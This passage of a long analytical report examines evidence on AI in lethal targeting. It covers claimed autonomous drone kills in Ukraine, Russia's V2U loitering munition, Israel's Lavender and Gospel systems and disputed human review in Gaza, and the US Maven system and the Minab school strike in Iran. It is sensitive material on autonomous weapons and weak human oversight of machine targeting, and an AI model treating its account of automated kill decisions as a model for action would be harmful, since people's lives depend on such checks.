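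AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was no video or any other connection to the drones. This made the test fully autonomous, but it also means there is no footage of what the drones attacked. Soldiers on both sides were fighting over Chasiv Yar, so a crew that found two bodies and a wrecked truck would need to rule out artillery or another drone. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and was speaking at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy, so he may have had a reason to exaggerate, although advertising a drone that kills everything it sees could put off governments that promise human control.

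Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. The interview is more specific than the Libyan report because a named person describes a particular test and says plainly that no operator was involved. But it is one man's account, so the killings are unproven. The unit's launch records, footage from the piloted drones and testimony from someone outside the company could change that. AVbrief reports that his company hasn't repeated the trial, so the trial would be weak evidence about normal practice even if every detail were true.

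### What a recovered drone can show

Russia has said much less about its drones than Ukraine has, so the evidence comes largely from wreckage. The most discussed example is the V2U, a catapult-launched loitering munition with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate (HUR) said the V2U's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025).

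Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) traces the V2U's first known use in combat to February 2025, in the Sumy region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered examples, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine has recovered several of the drones, and a Russian outlet's photographs appear to show one at a military event in Kazan in 2024. This evidence establishes that Russia has used the V2U, but not who or what chose its targets.

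| Part of the V2U | What it makes possible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson Orin computer module | Running recognition software on board | Whether that software navigates, follows a marked target or searches for one |
| Camera and 128-gigabyte drive | Matching the ground below to stored images | Whether the crew also loaded target profiles |
| Downward-facing laser sensor | Measuring terrain to navigate under jamming | Who chose the target |
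| Mobile-network router with a Ukrainian SIM card | Manual flight by an operator watching the video | Whether anyone was at the controls |

The first three parts would be useful in a drone that only needed to navigate without GPS. A drone that always worked alone would not need the router, which may be for manual flight, communication between drones, or both. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* confirms that operators can take manual control. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* says the drone could detect and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained the models well, but nobody can tell from the circuit board whether they did.

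Analysts could learn more from the software. A list of the objects a drone can recognise would show whether it looks for trucks or only for landmarks. A flight log showing that the drone had no link when it first locked on to a target would be even more useful, as evidence of how the drone was used in one attack. Ukraine's published findings are mostly about parts and suppliers, which suits a government trying to tighten sanctions. HUR may know more than it has released, and its direct statement about target search deserves some weight. The V2U can therefore probably search for targets, though HUR is an enemy's intelligence service and hasn't shown how it knows.

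Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel depot with vehicles outside and a market with people in it. The drones formed a circle before diving, apparently identifying one another by the colours painted on their wings. He thought they had detected the vehicles and people and selected them as targets.

If he was right, the software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. Another possible explanation, according to Long War Journal, is that someone programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides often drive them. In that case, a person would have made the decision in advance. An operator could also have used the mobile link to choose the depot, or entered its coordinates before launch. The damage would look much the same in each case, and it remains unproven that software chose these targets.

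Evidence about later Russian weapons is thinner. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian military official called the Shahed MS001, a version of the Iranian-designed attack drone, a "digital predator" that identifies targets on its own. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no independent laboratory has publicly confirmed which processor was in the recovered Molniya, a smaller drone.

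In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the C-71. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, takes the module as a strong sign that the missile uses AI. The missile may well use AI, but it could do so to match terrain on its way to a building that a planner chose weeks earlier. Hobbyists and companies put the same module in civilian drones. The claim that any of the three weapons chooses its own targets in combat is unproven.

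### Sudan and other wars

Drones have spread to many other conflicts, but their use alone doesn't show that they attacked autonomously. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* mentions the heavy use of unmanned systems in Sudan, Myanmar, Ethiopia, Nagorno-Karabakh, northern Iraq and Syria, but gives no evidence that a drone in any of these conflicts chose its own target. Its example of an autonomous attack is the Kargu-2 in Libya.

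In August 2026 the UN warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target and kill people autonomously, according to an Associated Press story carried as Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026). That was cautious wording, since the UN's own experts had written about "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in Libya five years earlier. The warning was also general, and no public report from 2026 appears to identify a particular weapon in Sudan and show that it selected what it hit, so autonomous targeting there is unproven. Terminal guidance may well have reached Sudan or Myanmar already, since a module can cost less than the drone that carries it, but a person would still choose the target.

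## Israel's targeting software in Gaza: disputed accounts of human review

The Israeli military and its critics agree that, in the bombing of Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, software proposed targets and people approved the strikes. They disagree about how much those people checked. Most of the dispute concerns two decision-support systems: the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which lists people.

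### From data to a strike

Israel's Lavender software gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Israel gathers phone records, locations and social media contacts on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender has learned from the records of known militants which traits they tend to share, such as changing phones often or belonging to a WhatsApp group with another militant, and it looks for those traits in everyone else. A plumber who bought a second-hand phone that used to belong to a Hamas fighter would score highly because of the phone's history.

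Officers decide what score makes someone a possible target. If the plumber scores above that, an intelligence officer is supposed to check him. Staff can then enter his name in a tracking program called Where's Daddy?, which alerts them when his phone reaches a particular place, often the family home. The staff estimate how many civilians are in the building and choose a bomb, and an officer approves the strike.

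Estimates of how many civilians are in a building can be rough. A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), found that officers typically assumed a building's residents had fled at the same rate as the surrounding neighbourhood. They judged that rate from phone use in each of 620 sectors of Gaza, although many people had no electricity to charge a phone.

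Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that Israel uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It also believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains a program on data about some people whom the military has labelled as militants and many more whom nobody has labelled. The data include no confirmed civilians, so the data alone can't show how often the program mistakes a civilian for a militant.

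Less is known about the Gospel. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the system draws on hundreds of smaller algorithms. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. The Gospel produces coordinates, an analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of sites and people to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that his staff had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

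### Twenty seconds

+972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. One had worked in the military's targeting centre, where staff followed a checklist and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former officer said a person looked at each target before an attack but didn't need to spend long on it.

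The Lavender investigation followed in April 2024, based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. A senior officer, "B.", gave the most detailed account of the review. He said that staff at first checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but later checked only that a low-ranking suspect was a man. Because the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women, a woman on the list was probably an error, and staff could tell by listening to the suspect's voice. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

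Several of the officers described checking only that the target was male, but the 20-second figure is B.'s estimate of his own work and covers only one stage. Somebody still had to find the suspect and consider how many civilians the strike might kill. However, these later stages don't test whether the suspect is a militant. The plumber would pass B.'s check because he is a man, and after that nobody would necessarily ask why Lavender had marked him.

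Lack of time doesn't fully explain such a short check. B. said he did dozens a day, and even 60 would have taken only 20 minutes, although he presumably had other work. Another officer's explanation was that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. If so, the military could have done more checking but chose to use the time elsewhere.

The later stages could fail too. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad, seven hours after intelligence officers last checked his location. Kingsley reports that the man had left by then and that the strike killed two women.

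### Ten per cent

The reported error rate comes from an internal test. According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to rely on Lavender's lists.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, so a 10 per cent error rate would mean it marked about 3,700 of them wrongly. How many people Israel killed by mistake can't be estimated from this figure, because the 37,000 were possible targets and nobody has published how many of them the military attacked. The error rate would also change with the score that officers required, so a sample taken at one cut-off can't show how many mistakes Lavender made at another. B. said that on days when they ran short of targets, they attacked people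 with lower scores.

The true error rate may well have been higher than 10 per cent. A link to Hamas is a looser test than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. One source said the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. If the people grading the sample counted such workers as correct identifications, they would have missed some of the most serious errors. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. A grader who only confirmed that the name on the file belonged to a militant wouldn't notice that another person was carrying the phone.

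The male-only check would have done little about any of this. If Lavender marked 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten were women, the check would remove the two women. That would leave eight mistakes among 98 people, so the error rate would still be about 8 per cent.

None of the accounts covers how often human analysts made the same kind of mistake. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He might be right, but finding out would require testing both.

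### The military's reply

In a written reply to The Guardian's questions, which the newspaper published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, also defended Lavender in public, according to UPI (2024).

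The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a presentation given a year earlier, in February 2023, by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Human Rights Watch reports that he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The military may be distinguishing between a database called Lavender and the program that scores the people in it. Sixteen soldiers and officials described Lavender to the New York Times as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Their account supports calling Lavender a database, but leaves open whether the people listed were scored.

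The military also said that its directives require an analyst to verify each target independently. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, gave a similar account, in which the software does only preliminary work before lawyers and senior intelligence officers examine its suggestions. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said that these reviewers sometimes reject a target and send it back.

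### How far the accounts conflict

Later investigations found that the checks varied widely. The New York Times spoke to more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the software.

| Account | Who described the checks | How they established that someone was a militant |
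|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine, April 2024 | Intelligence officers who used AI to generate targets | For low-ranking suspects, they relied on Lavender and checked only that the target was a man |
| Kingsley, December 2024 | At least eight officers, three of whom described reliance on Lavender | Some units needed to overhear the person discussing a role in Hamas's military wing, while in others a listing in Lavender was enough |
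| The Washington Post, December 2024 | Soldiers and others familiar with the software | The rule fell from two pieces of human intelligence to one, and some soldiers used none |
| Israeli military, 2024 | Official statements | An analyst independently verified every target |

Some of these differing accounts are probably compatible. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours, but that range covered both the Gospel's and Lavender's recommendations, while B.'s figure of 20 seconds was for one check on junior suspects. Elite units looking for senior commanders also had more time than the infantry divisions' intelligence staff, who had to find thousands of low-ranking fighters quickly.

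*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) reconciles the accounts by proposing that the military was describing what it had designed the software and rules to do, while the officers were describing what happened. This fits most of the evidence. One person told The Washington Post that halving the intelligence work early in the war was acceptable, but "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work".

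Elliott's explanation can't settle whether analysts had permission to use Lavender's lists without further verification, though. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army had approved this. The military told the New York Times that it was never policy, and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. Both accounts could be true only if the approval was informal or came from a commander who lacked the authority to give it.

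Superiors may not have known when an analyst had relied on Lavender. According to The Washington Post, an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports that reached senior commanders didn't distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. A former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew the difference.

It is also unclear how long the minimal checks lasted. An officer called "E." said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. But the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came only after about two weeks, and another source said that when ground troops entered Gaza, some weeks into the war, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. These accounts can't all be true of the whole army, though each may be accurate for the officer's own unit.

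Elliott also argued from the pace of the bombing. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty to review them. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that commanders can apply the law without a lawyer reading every file. The figure is also weak evidence about Lavender, because the army hadn't yet approved relying on its lists and many of the early targets came from the existing target bank, whose entries normally needed two independent sources and approval by a senior officer and a lawyer.

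### Weighing anonymous testimony

Cox had a stronger objection to the sources, which was that readers can't judge the credibility of people they can't identify. He also thought it dangerous to accuse an army of war crimes on evidence that no court would use to convict. Elliott answered that he trusted the journalists' methods and that the military's own statements supported many of the facts.

The officers had good reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. Yuval Abraham, who reported the Lavender story, said in *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a +972 Magazine podcast from late 2025, that he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim based only on testimony. Israel's military censor reviews such articles and can remove passages. Readers can't tell what is missing, and the censor's clearance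 doesn't confirm that an article is true.

Abraham said in a talk reported by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that some of his sources are whistleblowers and others see nothing wrong with what they did. Testimony from the second group is useful because they have less reason to exaggerate. B. had misgivings about the war but defended Lavender, and the officer who thought junior militants weren't worth the time was justifying the practice.

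Later reporting has backed part of the testimony. Two of the officers said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Eight months later, the New York Times described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, and said it had verified the order with officers who knew its contents. This makes the officers' testimony more believable, though it doesn't prove anything about the male-only check.

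The three news organisations' findings on Lavender also agree, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. By the standard applied to Libya and Ukraine, some units probably attacked people early in the war because Lavender had listed them, with little or no further check. How often they did so is unproven, because a few officers' accounts can show that a practice existed but are not a representative sample of the army. Human Rights Watch said it couldn't document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

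### Records that would settle it

A single document could settle the dispute over policy. If the army approved reliance on Lavender about two weeks into the war, there may be an order or message with a date, a signature and conditions. The results of the accuracy test would show what the graders counted as a correct answer, and a history of the cut-off scores would show how far officers lowered them.

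To find out what analysts did, investigators would need the software's activity logs, if it kept them. The logs could show when an analyst opened a file, whether they looked at the underlying intelligence, and when they approved or refused the target. The investigators should choose files at random from several units and different weeks of the war, because the military might supply files from its most careful unit and a whistleblower might leak files from its worst.

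Even complete logs wouldn't show how many of the people killed were the intended targets. Finding that out would require identifying the dead after each strike, and 11 officers told the New York Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed an attack.

### Developments since 2025

In 2025 +972 Magazine revealed an internal Israeli intelligence database which implied that 83 per cent of the people killed in Gaza were civilians. The figure is important evidence about the war's toll, but it doesn't measure how well analysts checked their targets. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five civilians, 83 per cent of the dead would still be civilians. The order of 7 October allowed up to 20 civilian deaths per strike.

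Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its technology the same year. +972 Magazine and its partners had reported that the unit kept a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers, and that the military used it to plan air strikes. Microsoft checked the reporting and confirmed it, which shows that a supplier can sometimes check a claim that outsiders can't. But Microsoft made its decision over mass surveillance, and did not establish whether anyone verified targets before strikes.

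South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice also raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. Abraham expects Israel to argue that it had a military objective for each strike. A target file that names a militant could support that argument, but the court could not tell from the file alone whether anyone had checked that the person was a militant.

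None of this testimony shows how Israeli analysts reviewed targets in Lebanon or Iran. Unit 8200 had spent years building a target bank for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and had bought faster computing for a war in the north, so AI probably helped produce some of the targets there. The military may have vetted those targets well before the fighting began. In Gaza, it used up much of its vetted list within days, and intelligence officers then came under intense pressure to find more.

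## The US campaign against Iran: people, Maven and 13,000 targets

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 with a target list that its staff had spent decades compiling. The deadliest reported strike of the war seems to have started with an outdated database entry. American forces relied heavily on AI in the campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. Officials have said a lot about how much faster the software made American forces, but very little about how people checked the targets.

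### What Maven does and where people act

The Maven Smart System is decision-support software from the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who were watching drone video sixteen hours a day. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the current version combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Maven also gained Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

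Suppose Iran has a radar station. Maven puts it on the map, and when a staff officer asks for a list of air-defence targets ranked by importance, the station appears near the top. Maven then identifies the American unit best placed to attack it and suggests a direction of attack and a munition. The officer picks a plan by clicking on it, and a commander orders the strike. Afterwards Maven processes the damage reports and can produce a new list within minutes.

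People set the priorities, choose from the lists and give the order. Officers are also supposed to review every target before a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the military could now go from identifying a target to "actioning that target, all from one system". His description covers Maven's design but not what an officer looks at before clicking.

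Maven's role also depends on the kind of target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites such as bases come from the list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise, and people review them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could be right if the software was mainly choosing and ranking sites already on the list. That would be a smaller role than finding 1,000 new targets, but it would still influence which listed sites the military attacked first.

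Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably changed since then, and these figures matter most for objects such as vehicles, which it has to recognise in an image. For a building that already has a label in a database, the danger is that the label is wrong.

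### "Days into seconds" and "weeks to hours"

In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" in just weeks. He said the number of Maven users had quadrupled to over 50,000. That total covers everyone from operators in the field to the president, so it does not show how many people check targets.

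The number of targets matches the White House's statement on 8 April that American forces had struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Klare reports that these included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. That leaves about 8,000 of other kinds. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but journalists documented the destruction of civilian facilities.

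Stanley also said the software had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the same statement, Stanley said the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These figures can't both describe the whole process of finding and striking a target, because a process that takes seconds can't include a step that takes hours.

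"Seconds" is believable for searching data. Stanley contrasts it with Iraq and Afghanistan, where analysts went through large amounts of drone footage by hand, and a program might well find every image of a radar station in a few seconds. "Hours" is more believable for planning, which involves deciding which aircraft or ship attacks which target, when, and with what. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the usual lead time for planning a day's air missions as 72 hours, so Stanley's "weeks" must include something more, perhaps the work of developing the targets. He doesn't say when either period starts or ends. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent checking that a target was correctly identified in its file.

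The XVIII Airborne Corps' comparison, in which 20 people did the work of 2,000, measures staff numbers, not time. It also comes from the Army's targeting cycle for artillery and missiles. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider planning air strikes significantly more complex, and they discuss savings there as something AI could still bring. So the comparison doesn't show that 20 people could have vetted the targets in Iran, or that they did.

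### How long could anyone have looked?

Still, 20 and 2,000 are useful low and high guesses at the number of reviewers. The 13,000 targets over 38 days average about 342 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. The pace was higher at the start, when American forces struck nearly 2,000 targets in four days, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026).

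The table assumes that each person spends ten hours a day checking targets, that every target gets equal time, and that all the checking happens on the day of the strike.

| Targets a day | One officer who approves everything | 20 reviewers | 2,000 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (average over 38 days) | 1 minute 45 seconds each | 35 minutes each | 58 staff hours each |
| 500 (first four days) | 1 minute 12 seconds each | 24 minutes each | 40 staff hours each |
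| 1,000 (Claude's reported suggestions on the first day) | 36 seconds each | 12 minutes each | 20 staff hours each |

The Pentagon has not published how many officers approved strikes in Iran. One officer could not have studied the files for every strike, but commanders can delegate approval.

The estimated time for each review depends almost as much on when the checking is assumed to have happened as on the number of reviewers. Consider two cases with 20 reviewers and the same 13,000 strikes. If staff had fully vetted 10,000 of the targets before the war, the remaining 3,000 would come to about 79 a day, and the reviewers would have had two and a half hours for each. If nobody had vetted anything in advance, and the reviewers had to go through five proposals for every target that American forces struck, they would have had seven minutes for each proposal.

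Some evidence points to a heavy workload just before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, and that some of the intelligence on each target was several years old. This suggests that the early vetting may have been rushed for some targets, but it doesn't show how many.

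It is also unclear what the military counts as a target. A base with five buildings could be one target or five, and an officer can check five neighbouring buildings much faster than five sites in different cities. The total number of strikes therefore can't show whether the review was hasty or careful. Accounts of one strike, on a school in the southern city of Minab, reveal more about the checking than the campaign totals.

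### The strike on the school in Minab

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. AP News (2026) reports that a father who came for his ten-year-old son offered a lift to two relatives, aged six and seven, who said their own father was on his way. He was at a supermarket about ten minutes later when he heard the explosions.

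According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, three missiles struck the compound, and the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first strike. AP could not verify how many munitions hit the school, but satellite images showed damage to at least five buildings in the compound. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to Just Security. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

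Reported death tolls vary. In March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and in May Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Later counts include one by the prosecutor in Minab, reported in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), and one by the conflict monitor Airwars, reported by AP. AP and Cohen's CNN story, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, give Iranian state media's figure differently.

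| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children, with a possible total of up to 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to AP | 168 |
| Iranian state media, according to Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |

The prosecutor's and Airwars' figures are the best supported. Airwars spent months verifying identities, and its count nearly matches the prosecutor's, although the two classify some of the dead differently. Cohen's version may mistakenly give the total as the number of children. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many reports call the place a girls' school.

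### The old label and the missed note

The school building used to belong to the naval base. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between them, and the school gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows the separate entrances appearing between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school had also had an online presence for years, and Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses.

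The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies Central Command with data on potential targets, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that data to produce coordinates for the strike without checking it against recent images.

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the database. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people developing targets never learned of it.

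The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in data. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and in 2020 Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The military was using some of the newest commercial AI alongside a database that couldn't receive an analyst's note.

### The checks that failed

Several checks should have caught the mistake. American doctrine requires staff to use all available intelligence to confirm what a site is currently used for before they propose it as a target. According to Just Security, the process probably failed at this stage. Staff can also test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target in an optional step called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on a campaign's first day, but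 it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

The reviewers who looked at targets in the last day or two before a strike could have asked for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. According to Albergotti, they would normally do this after noticing an anomaly, and anyone looking only at outdated information would have had little reason to suspect one. Likewise, a military lawyer who reads that a building belongs to a naval base will conclude that it is a lawful target, and will be right if the file is correct. Additional reviewers added little protection as long as they all relied on the same label.

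The Pentagon's "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, mosques and similar places could have provided an independent check. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office responsible for reducing civilian harm, told AP that it was well known there that the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the office's size. Bryant has an interest in defending his old office, but he was in a position to know what it was working on. His account doesn't establish that the update would have covered Minab in time.

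In the most damaging report, Cohen writes for CNN that databases carried warnings that the intelligence on some potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that staff sometimes don't verify information in the opening days of a war.

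If CNN's sources are right, the failure was almost the reverse of automation bias, because people went ahead despite the system's warnings not to trust its data. Requiring a commander's approval would not have helped, because the commanders themselves set the warnings aside. It might have helped if the software had held back each target until someone looked at a recent image of it.

### Human error, or the software's influence

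Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. The evidence about the database supports their account of where the error came from. The label was probably correct when someone first entered it. It then stayed unchanged for a decade, which can happen without any AI.

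Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts want software that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and refers anything odd to a person. That sounds worth having, but a tool can only prevent this kind of mistake if someone has set it up to look for it. The military already had image-comparison software and a language model that could summarise documents when the missiles hit the school.

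Natali Gbele, a legal researcher writing for Völkerrechtsblog, replies that it is misleading to separate human error from the software people were using. Maven filters and presents the intelligence, so it affects what a reviewer notices and what seems to need checking. Just Security similarly suggests that a tool like Maven may have passed on the old label and made it look more reliable than it was. A reviewer who saw the school on an up-to-date map, marked as part of the base and matched with a suitable missile, might not think to ask how old the marking was, though they probably would have if they had seen the same entry on a visibly old index card.

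This could have happened in Minab, but neither article shows that it did. Armies also make such mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. Maven could turn a record into a strike plan faster, which would leave people less opportunity to notice that the record is old.

More recent reporting has made the officials' explanation less certain. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that the military's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. Klare had written in May that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but that it was unclear whether AI had played a role in the strike. "Overreliance" could mean that Maven moved the compound up the list, that a summary of the file left out the date of the images, or that staff skipped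 a manual check because they trusted the system. These problems would need quite different remedies. Several news organisations have cited American officials on the outdated data, so that point is well supported, but AI's role is still unproven.

Central Command's Admiral Cooper promised on 11 March that humans would always make the final decisions. The New York Times published the preliminary findings on Minab the same day. Cooper's statement may well be true of the strike on the school, since people seem to have approved it. If CNN is right, they did so after a warning.

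### What the military has released

The Pentagon has not published its findings, and almost everything in the press about them comes from unnamed officials. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, two initial damage reviews had indicated that the United States was responsible. The military then opened a formal investigation, which OPB said would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and in April submitted a report, which Central Command has held since.

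A third, more thorough damage review, which the DIA normally conducts, had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike and said the Pentagon was trying to limit the harm to itself. A year earlier, a DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official, however, told CNN that the third review had not begun because the formal investigation was meant to replace it.

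Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In June senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon released the report (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the report again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, told Fox News that month, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." By contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details of the operation after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

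In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The State Department dismissed that conclusion as not credible. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the military's own report would not be released until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A month after the elections, the Pentagon still appeared not to have released it.

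## How well people check what a machine recommends

People approved the strike on the school in Minab, Iran, without catching a mistake in the target's file. The case for requiring human approval assumes that people will think before approving, but too little is public about the strikes in Iran to test that assumption. Air-defence accidents are better documented because investigators could compare crews' recollections with their computers' records. Researchers have also tested the assumption on volunteers.

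### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship used Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and directs missiles at them. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used.

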